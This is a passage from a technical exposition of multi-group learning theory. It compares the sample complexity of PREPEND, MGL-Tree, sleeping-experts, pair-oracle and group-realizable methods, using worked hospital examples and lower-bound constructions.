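The middle step holds because the algorithm makes the change only if the empirical improvement is at least $2U(g')$, so the true risk on $g'$ does not rise. The risk on any larger group containing $g'$ does not rise either, since predictions elsewhere in that group stay the same. Groups disjoint from $g'$ are unaffected. This argument fails for a general overlapping family, because an update may change predictions on only part of another group and increase the risk there, as the age rule did at the clinic.

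For finite classes, the final guarantee is

$$L(f \mid g) \le \min_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) + 36\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|G||H|) + \ln(8/\delta)}{n_g}} \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

The sample size is of order $\ln(|G||H|)/(\varepsilon^2\gamma)$, without the extra factor of $1/(\gamma\varepsilon)$. The constants are still large. With 1,000 groups, 1,000 predictors and $\delta = 0.05$, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about four million examples from the group in question.

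Deng and Hsu also analyse the simpler method of running ERM separately in each leaf. If a group consists of $k$ equally large leaves, each has $n_g/k$ examples, so the error bound for the group is about $\sqrt{k}$ times as large. Six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands give 36 leaves, which makes the bound for the whole population six times as large. MGL-Tree avoids this by using a small group's own predictor only where the data clearly support it. In Deng and Hsu's experiments on census data, it was generally at least as accurate as PREPEND.

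The tree's guarantee covers only hierarchical families of groups. The hospital's older patients and the patients at its clinic overlap without being nested, so no hierarchical family contains both groups. If the tree divides patients by clinic first and then by age, "older patients in the whole network" is a union of leaves but not a group in the tree. Averaging the guarantees for those leaves gives a bound for all older patients, but its accuracy depends on the small number of older patients at each clinic. For arbitrary finite families, Tosh and Hsu reach the square-root rate with a technique called sleeping experts, but the resulting predictor is randomised and far more complicated than a list or a tree.

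## Reaching the single-group rate on every group at once

An analyst who cares about only one group can run ERM on that group's examples and get an excess conditional risk of order $\sqrt{\ln|H|/n_g}$. Tosh and Hsu reach almost the same rate with a single predictor on every group in a finite family $G$, with only $\ln|H|$ replaced by $\ln(|G||H|)$. If $H$ contains 1,000 predictors, a guarantee for 1,000 groups takes about twice as much data from each group as a guarantee for one.

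Earlier algorithms needed far more data. Tosh and Hsu calculate that Rothblum and Yona's original algorithm requires a sample of order $1/(\varepsilon^8\delta^4\gamma)$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires 256 times as much data. Halving it requires eight times as much for PREPEND and four times as much for the method described next.

### One expert for every pair

The method comes from online learning, in which cases arrive one at a time and an algorithm has to predict each label before seeing it. The algorithm uses a set of experts, which are rules that supply predictions, and the goal is to do almost as well as the best of them. In the sleeping-experts problem, an expert may be asleep in some rounds, meaning that it makes no prediction. The algorithm has to do almost as well as each expert only over the rounds in which that expert is awake.

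Blum and Lykouris had already used sleeping experts to protect groups in the online setting. Tosh and Hsu apply them to a fixed training set by creating one expert for every pair $(g, h)$. The expert predicts $h(x)$ if $x$ is in $g$ and sleeps otherwise, so it is awake on exactly the $n_g$ training examples in $g$.

Several algorithms solve the sleeping-experts problem. The one below is a simplified form of an algorithm that Sun and colleagues analyse. Every pair has a weight $w_{g,h}$, which starts at $1/N$ with $N = |G||H|$, and every group has a learning rate $\eta_g$ of at most 1/2. We assume that $G$ includes the whole population, so some pair is always awake. Round $t$ has four steps:

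1. The input $x_t$ arrives and wakes every pair whose group contains it.
2. The algorithm picks one awake pair at random, with probability proportional to $\eta_g w_{g,h}$, and uses its prediction.
3. The label $y_t$ arrives. Let $\hat\ell_t$ be the algorithm's expected loss, which is the average loss of the awake pairs under these probabilities.
4. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each awake pair by $1 + \eta_g\big(\hat\ell_t - \ell(h(x_t), y_t)\big)$. Pairs with a below-average loss gain weight, and sleeping pairs keep the weight they had.

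Take the earlier example with two overlapping groups, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the predictors "always $+1$" and "always $-1$". The two groups cover the population, so four experts are enough. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weights change as follows over two rounds:

| Expert | Start | After a case in $g_1$ only, label $+1$ | After a case in both groups, label $+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$, always $+1$ | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.301 |
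| $g_1$, always $-1$ | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.201 |
| $g_2$, always $+1$ | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.274 |
| $g_2$, always $-1$ | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

In this example, every fixed mixture of the two predictors has an excess of at least 1/9 on at least one group. The experts can get below 1/9 on both groups because their probabilities depend on which groups contain the case. Suppose the weight is 0.99 on "$g_1$, always $+1$" and 0.01 on "$g_2$, always $-1$". Only the second expert is active on a case in $g_2$ alone, so the prediction is $-1$ despite that expert's small weight. A case in both groups gets $+1$ with probability 0.99. These weights almost reproduce the decision list "$+1$ on $g_1$, $-1$ elsewhere", with an excess of about 0.002 on $g_1$ and none on $g_2$.

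### The regret bound

The regret against a pair $(g, h)$ is the algorithm's total expected loss on the examples in $g$, minus the total loss of $h$ on them:

$$R_{g,h} = \sum_{t:\,x_t \in g}\big(\hat\ell_t - \ell(h(x_t), y_t)\big).$$

No single weight can exceed 1, because the total weight stays at 1. Step 4 adds $\eta_g w_{g,h}(\hat\ell_t - \ell(h(x_t), y_t))$ to each awake pair's weight, and these amounts sum to zero because $\hat\ell_t$ is the average of the awake pairs' losses, weighted by $\eta_g w_{g,h}$.

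A pair that kept beating the algorithm would, however, gain weight in every awake round. Its final weight is $1/N$ times the product of its factors. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1+v) \ge v - v^2$ for $|v| \le 1/2$ gives

$$0 \ge -\ln N + \eta_g R_{g,h} - \eta_g^2 n_g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_{g,h} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta_g} + \eta_g n_g.$$

The choice $\eta_g = \sqrt{\ln N/n_g}$ makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most $2\sqrt{n_g \ln N}$. This requires $n_g \ge 4\ln N$, since the learning rate must be at most 1/2.

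With three groups and 1,000 predictors, the regret on the hospital's 3,000 older patients is at most 310, or 0.10 per patient. On the clinic's 200 older patients it is at most 80, or 0.40 per patient. Each group needs its own learning rate to achieve these bounds, because a rate suited to 3,000 examples is too small for 200.

The best learning rate depends on $n_g$, which an online algorithm does not know in advance. Tosh and Hsu, whose related algorithm is called MLC-Hedge, use half of the sample to estimate the group sizes. Sun and colleagues instead adjust the learning rates as examples arrive. This lets them use the whole sample but adds $\ln\ln n$ to the $\ln N$ term. For a million examples, $\ln\ln n$ is only 2.6.

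### From rounds to a predictor

The hospital needs a predictor for new patients, but so far the algorithm has produced only a sequence of weights. The online-to-batch step builds a predictor by keeping the weights from the start of every round. For a new case $x$, the predictor picks one of the $n$ rounds at random, uses that round's weights to draw one of the pairs whose groups contain $x$, and returns that pair's prediction.

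The guarantee carries over because the weights at the start of round $t$ depend only on the earlier examples. Example $t$ is therefore a fresh test case for them. Fix a group $g$, let $h_g$ be the best predictor in $H$ for it, and let $W_t$ be the contribution of round $t$ to the regret against $(g, h_g)$, which is zero if $x_t$ lies outside $g$. Given the earlier examples, the expected value of $W_t$ is $P(g)$ times the excess conditional risk of that round's rule. Adding up the rounds gives, for the final predictor $f$,

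$$nP(g)\big[L(f \mid g) - L(h_g \mid g)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}[W_t \mid \text{earlier examples}], \qquad R_{g,h_g} = \sum_{t=1}^n W_t.$$

The two sums differ only by chance. Since $W_t$ is zero outside the group and between $-1$ and 1 inside it, the variance of the difference is at most $nP(g)$. Sun and colleagues apply a form of Bernstein's inequality that allows each term to depend on earlier ones, and then divide by $nP(g)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every group satisfies

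$$L(f \mid g) - L(h_g \mid g) \le \frac{R_{g,h_g}}{nP(g)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|G|/\delta)}{nP(g)}} + \frac{\ln(|G|/\delta)}{nP(g)}.$$

The regret is at most about $2\sqrt{n_g\ln(|G||H|)}$, and $n_g$ is close to $nP(g)$, so the first term is about $2\sqrt{\ln(|G||H|)/n_g}$. A group's regret and random fluctuation both grow with the square root of its number of awake rounds, so its error scales as $1/\sqrt{nP(g)}$. Dividing a bound for the whole sample by $P(g)$ would give the larger rate $1/(P(g)\sqrt{n})$.

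The proof also avoids counting possible outputs, the step that gave PREPEND its cube-root rate. Each rule is tested on an example that was not used to build it, so the bound does not depend on the complexity of the final predictor, which combines $n$ sets of weights. The same predictor can achieve a smaller error on groups that satisfy a Bernstein condition, the subject of the next section.

Tosh and Hsu state their guarantee in terms of $n_g$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

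$$L(f \mid g) - \min_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) \le 60q + 16q^2 \quad \text{for every } g \in G, \qquad q = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|G||H|) + \ln(64/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

For 1,000 groups, 1,000 predictors and $\delta = 0.05$, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 12.5 million examples from the group. The analysis by Sun and colleagues, with their explicit regret bound, lowers this to about 62,000. For a group of probability 0.02, that means about three million records in total, compared with two trillion under the theorem for PREPEND. The lower requirement is still about 70 times the number the union bound requires to estimate the same risks to the same accuracy.

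The main practical drawback is that the predictor is random. Two patients with identical records can receive different predictions, and so can the same patient if the record is run twice. A clinician would find that hard to accept, and a decision list does not have this problem.

### What the number of groups costs

Sun and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the $\sqrt{\ln|G|}$ in the error, even when $H$ contains only two constant predictors. In their construction, each record consists of a person's independent yes-or-no answers to $m$ questions, and the label depends weakly on one of the answers. The label is 1 with probability $1/2 + \tau$ for people who answered yes to that question and $1/2 - \tau$ for people who answered no. For each question, $G$ contains the group who answered yes and the group who answered no, so it has $2m$ groups, each with probability one half.

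On the two groups for the question that matters, the best constant has an error of $1/2 - \tau$. A predictor can match it on both only by following the answers to that question, so the learner has to find the right question among $m$. When $\tau$ is about $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$, the data do not identify it reliably. For any learner, some choice of the question leaves an excess of at least

$$\frac{1}{64}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|G|)}{nP(g)}}$$

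on some group with probability at least 1/4.

A second construction shows why running ERM separately in each cell (each set of inputs with the same group memberships) does much worse. There are $m$ equally likely inputs, and each of the $m$ groups omits a different input, so every input is its own cell. Label 1 has probability $1/2 + \tau$ at every input, and $H$ again contains the two constants. "Always 1" is the best predictor for every group, and a majority vote over the whole sample would find it easily.

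ERM in each cell has to learn this separately $m$ times, from $n/m$ examples each time. With $m = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the vote in a cell of 100 examples has a standard deviation as large as the bias, so about one cell in six gets the wrong label. The excess risk is about 0.016, while the pooled vote has practically none. In general, Sun and colleagues show that the method's excess risk can be of order $\sqrt{|G|/(nP(g))}$. With 1,000 groups, $\sqrt{|G|}$ is 32 and $\sqrt{\ln|G|}$ is 2.6.

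### Infinite families of groups

Neither the weights nor the logarithm of $|G||H|$ makes sense for infinite classes. For an infinite $H$ and a finite $G$, Tosh and Hsu train one predictor per group by ERM on half of the data and run the sleeping-experts algorithm with these predictors on the other half. They leave open the harder case of an infinite $G$.

Sun and colleagues solve it for binary classification by using half of the data to choose the groups as well. Many groups in $G$ contain exactly the same training inputs, and the method keeps one representative for each distinct set of inputs. A group $g$ and its representative $g'$ agree on all $n$ inputs in the first half, so the region where they differ contains none of those inputs. The probability of that region is therefore at most of order $d_G \ln n/n$, by the kind of bound for empty events described earlier. Replacing $g$ by $g'$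 changes the conditional risk of any predictor by at most twice that probability divided by $P(g)$, which is negligible compared with the square-root error.

The method then trains a predictor for each representative and runs the sleeping-experts algorithm on the second half. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the excess conditional risk is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_H + d_G)\ln(n/\delta)}{nP(g)}} \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

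Apart from constants, this is the rate at which one sample estimates all the conditional risks. So the answer to Tosh and Hsu's question is yes for binary classification, where learning one predictor for all groups takes about as much data as estimating how well each member of $H$ does on each group.

This requires a separate ERM run for each representative, and a family of VC dimension $d_G$ can pick out up to $(n+1)^{d_G}$ subsets of $n$ inputs, each with its own representative. For the groups "older than $a$ with a body mass index below $b$", 10,000 inputs allow up to 100 million runs. Groups defined by small decision trees over the whole record would require far too many runs to be feasible.

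### An oracle in place of enumeration

Even finite classes can be too large to list. With 1,000 groups, 1,000 predictors and 10,000 records, the final predictor has to store a million weights for each of 10,000 rounds. Okoroafor replaces the list with an ERM oracle over pairs $(g, h)$ of a group and a predictor. For any case, a pair has four possible outputs, because the case is inside or outside $g$ and $h$ predicts one of two labels. The oracle receives cases with weights attached to these outputs and returns the pair with the best weighted total.

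The algorithm runs a game between a learner, which predicts labels, and an opponent, which chooses pairs $(g, h)$ of a group $g$ and a member $h$ of $H$. On a training example in $g$, the pair's payoff is the learner's loss minus the loss of $h$, and on any other example it is zero. If a pair's total payoff is large, the learner does much worse than $h$ on $g$, so the goal is to keep every pair's total small.

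The opponent uses follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the past payoffs and uses the oracle to find the pair with the highest total. The noise prevents small changes in the data from causing abrupt changes in the choice. Because training inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, Okoroafor can use a recent bound under which the opponent's total payoff is almost as high as that of the best single pair. If an adversary could choose the inputs, no algorithm with such an oracle could guarantee low regret in much less time than the square root of the number of experts.

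Before each round, the learner draws $n$ pairs from the opponent's current strategy. When the input arrives, the learner picks at random one of the drawn pairs whose group contains the input, and copies its prediction. Suppose 40 of the drawn groups contain the input, and 10 of the 40 predictors are wrong about the label. The learner's expected loss is 10/40, which sums to 10 over the 40 comparisons. This equals the total loss of the 40 predictors, so the average payoff of the drawn pairs is zero, whatever the label is. Since the opponent's total payoff is almost zero and the best pair's is only a little larger, no pair can have a large total.

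That total is of order $\sqrt{n(d_G + d_H)}$, up to logarithms. Averaging the learner's rules over the rounds, as before, turns this into a bound for new cases. A sample of order

$$\frac{d_G + d_H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for a mass-weighted excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ on every group, again up to logarithms. Earlier oracle-based methods needed about $1/\varepsilon^3$.

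Okoroafor also proves a matching lower bound, which holds even for learners with unlimited computing power. The bound assumes that $G$ contains the whole population and the complement of each of its groups, and that $H$ contains some predictor $h$ and its opposite, $-h$. Because the whole population is a group, a multi-group learner also solves the ordinary agnostic problem for $H$, which requires order $d_H/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

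The term for $d_G$ comes from a different class, the rules that equal $h$ inside some group $g$ and $-h$ outside it, which has VC dimension $d_G$. A multi-group learner has excess at most $\varepsilon$ over $h$ on $g$ and at most $\varepsilon$ over $-h$ on the complement, so its overall excess over the combined rule is at most $2\varepsilon$. It therefore solves the agnostic problem for a class of dimension $d_G$, which takes order $d_G/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Some condition on the classes is necessary, because if $H$ contained only one predictor, the learner could return it without any data.

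The predictor is random here too, but Okoroafor can remove the randomness if the inputs have a computable order, such as the alphabetical order of the records. The method sorts a fresh sample of inputs and uses it to divide the input space into small intervals. It draws one fixed random threshold for each interval and predicts $+1$ for an input if the random predictor's probability of predicting $+1$ is above that threshold. Errors from individual intervals largely cancel within each group. Errors at a single record shared by many patients would not cancel, so the method uses a separate labelled sample to find the better label for common records. These steps take order $(d_G + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ further examples and no oracle calls.

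### How realistic the oracle is

An ERM oracle is a useful abstraction because good heuristics exist for many single classes, even where exact ERM is intractable. However, Okoroafor shows, by encoding the maximum-cut problem, that the pair oracle cannot in general be built from one routine that searches $G$ and another that searches $H$.

In the encoding, a group assigns a sign $s_i$, $+1$ or $-1$, to each of the graph's $v$ nodes, and a predictor assigns a second set of signs $t_i$. The objective adds $v + 1$ for each node where $s_i = t_i$ and subtracts $v + 1$ for each node where they differ. For each connection between nodes $i$ and $j$, it also subtracts $s_i t_j + s_j t_i$. The reward for agreement outweighs the connection terms, so the best predictor copies the group's signs. The problem is then to give opposite signs to the ends of as many connections as possible, which is the maximum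 cut problem. If either set of signs is fixed, however, the other is easy to optimise, because each sign can be set separately.

The number of calls is another obstacle. The algorithm makes about $n^2$ of them, or 100 million for 10,000 records, and stores as many pairs. These counts are polynomial, consistent with the theorem, but too large for a hospital to use the algorithm in practice.

### The price of a conditional guarantee

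The $\varepsilon$ in the bound for the pair oracle limits mass-weighted excess risk. To guarantee a conditional excess of $\varepsilon$ on groups of probability $\gamma$, the algorithm has to run with accuracy $\gamma\varepsilon$, and the sample size becomes

$$\frac{d_G + d_H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The sleeping-experts bound has $\gamma$ in the denominator where this one has $\gamma^2$, because the opponent's regret bound here is of order $\sqrt{n}$ for every pair, however rarely its group occurs. For a group with 1% of the population, the bound on regret per group member is therefore ten times what a regret bound of order $\sqrt{n_g}$ would give.

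The groups defined by age and body mass index have $d_G = 2$, and the hospital's weighted sums have $d_H = 10$. For $\gamma = 0.01$ and a conditional excess of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the pair-oracle bound requires 12 million examples, while the bound of Sun and colleagues for infinite families requires 120,000. With 12 million examples, the oracle algorithm would make more than $10^{14}$ calls.

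The lower bound of order $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ also concerns mass-weighted risk, so it does not show that the factor $1/\gamma^2$ is necessary. The result for infinite families shows that a factor of $1/\gamma$ is enough if computation is unlimited. Okoroafor leaves open whether a learner that makes polynomially many oracle calls can achieve $1/\gamma$ for general classes.

### When each case belongs to few groups

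Restricting the overlaps removes both the pair oracle and the factor $1/\gamma^2$. Okoroafor assumes that every input belongs to at most $k$ groups and that a program can list them. Hierarchical groups satisfy this with $k$ equal to the depth of the tree. Groups defined by the values of some subset of $a$ attributes, such as "female", "over 65" and "female and over 65", satisfy it with $k = 2^a$.

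The group probabilities then add up to at most $k$, because their sum is the expected number of groups that contain a random case. At most $k/\gamma$ groups can therefore have probability $\gamma$ or more. With ten attributes of five values each, there are about 60 million possible groups, since each attribute can take one of its values or remain unspecified. Each case belongs to 1,024 of them, so at most 102,400 have a probability of at least 0.01. The algorithm uses this in three steps:

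1. List the groups of each case in an unlabelled sample, and keep every group that contains at least a share $\gamma/2$ of the cases. With high probability, this finds all groups of probability $\gamma$ or more, and it never keeps more than $2k/\gamma$ groups.
2. Run ERM over $H$ on the labelled examples of each group it has kept.
3. Run a sleeping-experts algorithm on fresh labelled examples, with one expert per group: the predictor that step 2 trained for it.

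The algorithm never searches over pairs. The trained predictor for $g$ learns from about $nP(g)$ examples and competes only on the rounds in which $g$ is awake, so the error again adapts to the group's size. For a conditional excess of $\varepsilon$, the sample size is of order $(d_H + \ln(k/\delta))/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$, up to logarithms. The dimension $d_G$ does not appear separately because the assumption already forces it to be at most $1 + \log_2 k$. The predictor is random. The rounding method described above can make it deterministic, but the rounding guarantee is mass-weighted, so applying it to small groups brings back the factor $1/\gamma^2$.

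In the group-realizable setting, the same approach gives a deterministic predictor and a faster rate. Each trained predictor makes no errors on its group's training examples. In step 3, the algorithm takes a weighted majority vote among the awake predictors, which are those whose groups contain the case. It halves the weight of every awake predictor that errs, and when the majority errs, it multiplies the weights of the awake predictors that were right by 3/2.

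The total weight never increases. When the majority is right, weights can only fall. When it is wrong, the correct side holds at most half of the awake weight, so its gain is no larger than the other side's loss. A predictor's weight grows each time it is right and the majority is wrong, but it cannot exceed the total, so the majority cannot make many such errors. With 1,600 groups, the majority makes at most 18 errors on any group, plus about 2.7 times the number that the group's own predictor makes. The final predictor takes a majority of the votes from all rounds. It errs on a case only if at least half of those votes are wrong, so this step at most doubles the average error.

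The sample size needed for a conditional risk of $\varepsilon$ is of order $(d_H + \ln(k/\delta))/(\gamma\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. Ardeshir and colleagues proposed a similar combination of trained predictors, which is efficient when the number of groups is moderate. They left open whether an algorithm with an ERM oracle could reach the fast rate for large families. Okoroafor settles this question for families with bounded membership.

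### What each method demands

The table gives the part of the sample size that depends on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, for a conditional excess of at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on every group of probability at least $\gamma = 0.01$. The full requirement also includes constants, logarithms and the complexity of the classes.

| Method | Leading factor | Value | What it needs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
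| Sleeping experts | $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^4$ | A weight for every pair | Randomised |
| Trained predictors, bounded membership | $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^4$ | ERM oracle for $H$, list of each case's groups | Randomised |
| Pair oracle | $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $10^6$ | ERM oracle over pairs | Randomised, or deterministic if inputs have an order |
| PREPEND | $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^3)$ | $10^7$ | Search over pairs in every update | Deterministic decision list |

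PREPEND's guarantee is weaker than the pair oracle's by only a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, and it makes far fewer searches, with at most $1/(\gamma\varepsilon)$ updates (1,000 here) compared with about $n^2$ oracle calls. It also returns a list that a person can read. An analyst with a good heuristic for the joint search might reasonably prefer it. For hierarchical groups, MGL-Tree is the natural choice because it combines the factor $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ with a deterministic output.

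With only three groups, the hospital can train one weighted sum for each group on half of its records and combine the three with sleeping experts on the other half. This takes seconds and doesn't need an oracle over pairs. The difficulty is that the hospital has only 200 records of older patients at the clinic. Half of them leaves 100 for fitting a rule from a class of VC dimension 10, and $\sqrt{10/100}$ is 0.32 before any constants.

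## When error on a group falls faster than the square-root rate

If some weighted sum made no errors on the older patients at the clinic, the rate would be $d_H/n_g$, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, the rate would be 0.1 instead of 0.32 with 100 records, and 0.001 instead of 0.032 with 10,000.

When some predictor makes no errors on the group, the error falls faster because a single mistake is enough to rule a predictor out. ERM on the group's examples then returns a predictor with no training errors, and a predictor with a conditional risk of 0.1 has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. The task is harder when the best predictor is wrong 12% of the time. ERM then has to distinguish it from one that is wrong 15% of the time, but over 100 examples the best predictor's measured error rate has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points,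 which is larger than the gap between the two.

The clinic with the reversed severity scale is a simple case of the group-realizable setting, because one rule is perfect at the clinic and the other is perfect elsewhere. This setting differs from ordinary realizability only when $G$ does not include the whole population as a group. If $G$ includes it, some member of $H$ must be perfect everywhere, and dividing the bound on overall risk by $P(g)$ already gives the fast rate.

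Two trained predictors can fit their groups' data perfectly and still disagree about a new patient who belongs to both groups. PREPEND resolves such conflicts, but doing so takes extra samples. Ardeshir and colleagues note that the sample size it needs falls only from order $1/\varepsilon^3$ to order $1/\varepsilon^2$ in this setting, when $1/\varepsilon$ should be possible.

### ERM over labellings that fit every group

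Ardeshir and colleagues reach the fast rate by running ERM over a larger class than $H$. It contains every labelling of the input space that agrees, on each group, with some member of $H$:

$$C = \{c : \text{for every } g \in G \text{ there is an } h \in H \text{ with } c(x) = h(x) \text{ for all } x \in g\}.$$

The true labelling $c^*$ belongs to $C$ by assumption, so ERM over $C$ means finding any member of $C$ that matches all the training labels. In the reversed-scale example, $C$ has four members, one for each way of assigning a rule to the clinic and a rule to everyone else. One patient from each group is enough to identify $c^*$.

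$C$ can have infinite VC dimension even when $G$ and $H$ each have VC dimension 1. Suppose the input space is infinite, each group consists of a single input, and $H$ contains only the two constant predictors. Because the groups are disjoint, each input can take either label independently of the others, so $C$ contains every possible labelling.

Classical theory offers no guarantee for ERM over such a class, because ERM can memorise the training set. The guarantee for groups still holds because it only covers errors inside one group at a time. An input with probability 0.01 almost certainly appears in a sample of 1,000, and any $c$ that matches the training data is then correct on it. An input that never appears is probably very rare, so an error there adds little mass-weighted risk.

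The general proof also counts errors inside groups. Inside each group $g$, every $c \in C$ agrees with some $h \in H$, so the two make the same errors there. On any $2n$ points, the groups pick out at most $S_G(2n)$ subsets, and within a given group the members of $H$ produce at most $S_H(2n)$ patterns of errors. The points that lie in $g$ and that $c$ gets wrong can therefore form at most $S_G(2n)\,S_H(2n)$ patterns, however many labellings $C$ contains.

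The relative deviation inequality now applies to these events. Let $a = P(g)L(c \mid g)$ be the mass-weighted risk of a $c$ that fits the training data. Its empirical version is zero, so the inequality reads $a \le 2\sqrt{aD/n}$, which gives $a \le 4D/n$. Dividing by $P(g)$, we find that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $c \in C$ that fits the data satisfies

$$L(c \mid g) \le \frac{4\big(\ln S_G(2n) + \ln S_H(2n) + \ln(4/\delta)\big)}{nP(g)} \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

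The constants here are small enough for the bound to be useful. With a million records, three groups, $d_H = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for a group of probability 0.02 is 0.028. Tosh and Hsu's simple uniform bound for the agnostic setting exceeds 1 for the same group.

To reach a conditional risk of $\varepsilon$ on all groups of probability at least $\gamma$, it is enough to have a sample of order

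$$\frac{(d_H + d_G)\ln\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\gamma\varepsilon}.$$

For $d_H + d_G = 12$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 12,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 120,000 in the agnostic setting. Learning on a single group already requires on the order of $d_H/\varepsilon$ examples, so the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

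The class $C$ does not help without the assumption. In the earlier example with two overlapping groups and two constant predictors, a member of $C$ must be constant on each group, and because the groups overlap, it must be the same constant on both. $C$ is then no larger than $H$, and neither constant is good enough for both groups.

### Why the search is hard

Ardeshir and colleagues also show that finding a member of $C$ that fits the data is NP-hard in general. They start from a known NP-complete problem about logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses with three entries, where each entry is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes exactly one entry in every clause true.

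They translate the formula into groups as follows:

1. Every variable and every clause becomes an input.
2. Every clause defines a group, which contains the clause's own input and the inputs of its three variables.
3. For each clause, $H$ contains predictors that label that clause's input $+1$ and all other clause inputs $-1$. On the clause's three variables, they follow one of the three patterns that make exactly one entry true. On other variables they are unrestricted.
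4. The training data consist of all the clause inputs, each with label $+1$.

Suppose some $c \in C$ fits these data. Within each clause's group, $c$ must match one of the predictors made for that clause, so exactly one of the clause's entries is true. A variable that appears in two clauses belongs to both groups, and $c$ gives it the same label in both. The labels of the variables therefore solve the original problem, and any solution to that problem yields such a $c$.

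This construction has only as many groups as clauses, and a quick scan finds a member of $H$ that fits any given set of labels. An ERM oracle for $H$ would therefore not help. The difficulty is choosing predictors for different groups that agree wherever the groups overlap.

### Combining predictors that disagree

A learner that may return a predictor outside $C$ does not need this agreement. Ardeshir and colleagues point to the earlier method of training one predictor per group and combining them with sleeping experts, here with a fixed learning rate of 1/2. The sample size is of order

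$$\frac{d_H\ln\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon} + \ln|G| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\gamma\varepsilon},$$

which is comparable to that of ERM over $C$ unless $\ln|G|$ is much larger than $d_G\ln(1/(\gamma\varepsilon))$.

The rate is fast because the regret hardly grows when the comparison predictor makes few errors. In the regret bound that Tosh and Hsu use, the only term that increases with the number of rounds is proportional to that predictor's losses. With 1,000 groups and one trained predictor for each, the algorithm's extra loss on any group is at most about 51 plus 0.86 times the loss of the group's own predictor. In the agnostic setting, the bound $2\sqrt{n_g\ln N}$ is 743 for the same million group-predictor pairs and a group of 10,000 examples.

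This method takes polynomial time if the number of groups is moderate and an error-free member of $H$ is easy to find. For weighted sums, an error-free member can be found efficiently if one exists, but finding a nearly optimal weighted sum can be intractable if none is error-free. Okoroafor's method for bounded membership, described earlier, extends the approach to very large families of groups.

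A plain majority vote among the trained predictors would be simpler still. It fits all the training data because every voter does. In the 2021 version of their paper, Tosh and Hsu give this vote the rate $\ln(|G||H|)/n_g$. However, their proof counts only $|G||H|$ possible votes, while there are up to $|H|^{|G|}$ ways to assign predictors to groups. With the correct count, the same argument yields

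$$L(f \mid g) \le \frac{16}{n_g}\left(2|G|\ln|H| + 2\ln|G| + \ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right) \quad \text{for every } g \in G,$$

which is useful for a few groups but not for thousands.

An unweighted vote can do badly with many groups. Suppose every label is $-1$ and a large group consists of 10,000 equally likely records. Each record also belongs to two small groups of its own, whose other members are extremely rare. $H$ contains "always $-1$" and, for each record, a rule that is wrong on that record only. A sample of 10,000 misses about 37% of the records. For each missed record, ERM may choose the rule that is wrong there for both small groups, since no training example contradicts it. These two groups then outvote the large group's correct prediction, so the vote is wrong on about 37% of the large group, even though nearly all 10,000 examples came from it. A sleeping-experts algorithm avoids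 this by giving more weight to the large group's predictor as it continues to predict correctly.

### One group fixed in advance, or all groups at once

So far the bounds have covered every group simultaneously. Under oblivious group choice, the learner's task is easier.

Suppose the groups are 1,000 equally large clinics. At any one clinic, either every patient has the adverse outcome or none does, so a single record reveals the outcome for all of that clinic's patients. With 3,000 records, the chance that a particular clinic is missing from the sample is 5%, so the learner meets an oblivious guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$. But about 50 clinics are missing. If the learner can only guess their labels, it will be wrong about every patient at roughly 25 clinics, and an auditor who examines the finished model can pick one of them. Seeing every clinic with probability 95% takes about 9,900 records.

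This is the coupon collector's problem, in which collecting all $m$ equally likely items takes about $m\ln m$ draws because the last few are slow to appear. Bergam, Deng and Hsu (March 2026) turned it into a lower bound for any learner in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*. Suppose there are about $1/\varepsilon$ inputs, no two of which share a group, and $H$ can give each of them either label. To keep the mass-weighted risk below $\varepsilon$ on all groups at once, a learner then needs on the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ examples, in addition to the usual $d_H/\varepsilon$. With $n$ examples, the error is of order $\ln n/n$ instead of $1/n$.

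A second paper, from October, strengthens the lower bound so that the logarithm multiplies the dimension too. In Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, the groups are all sets of $d$ inputs, and any labelling is possible. The learner can only guess the label of an input it has not seen, and any $d$ wrong guesses form a group. With probability at least one half, some group has a mass-weighted risk of at least

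$$\frac{d}{1024\,n}\ln\frac{n}{d}.$$

The family of groups in this example has VC dimension $d$, so the bound for ERM over $C$ is of order $d\ln n/n$ and matches the lower bound apart from constants.

What if $G$ is so rich that its VC dimension is infinite? The bound of Ardeshir and colleagues is then vacuous, but the October paper proves that ERM over $C$ still works. If $d$ is the largest VC dimension of $C$ restricted to a single group, then with high probability every group has a mass-weighted risk of order

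$$\frac{d\ln^2 n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

No measure of the complexity of $G$ appears, which is plausible because each additional group also strengthens the assumption. For example, if every subset of the input space is a group, then the whole population is a group, and $C$ shrinks to $H$.

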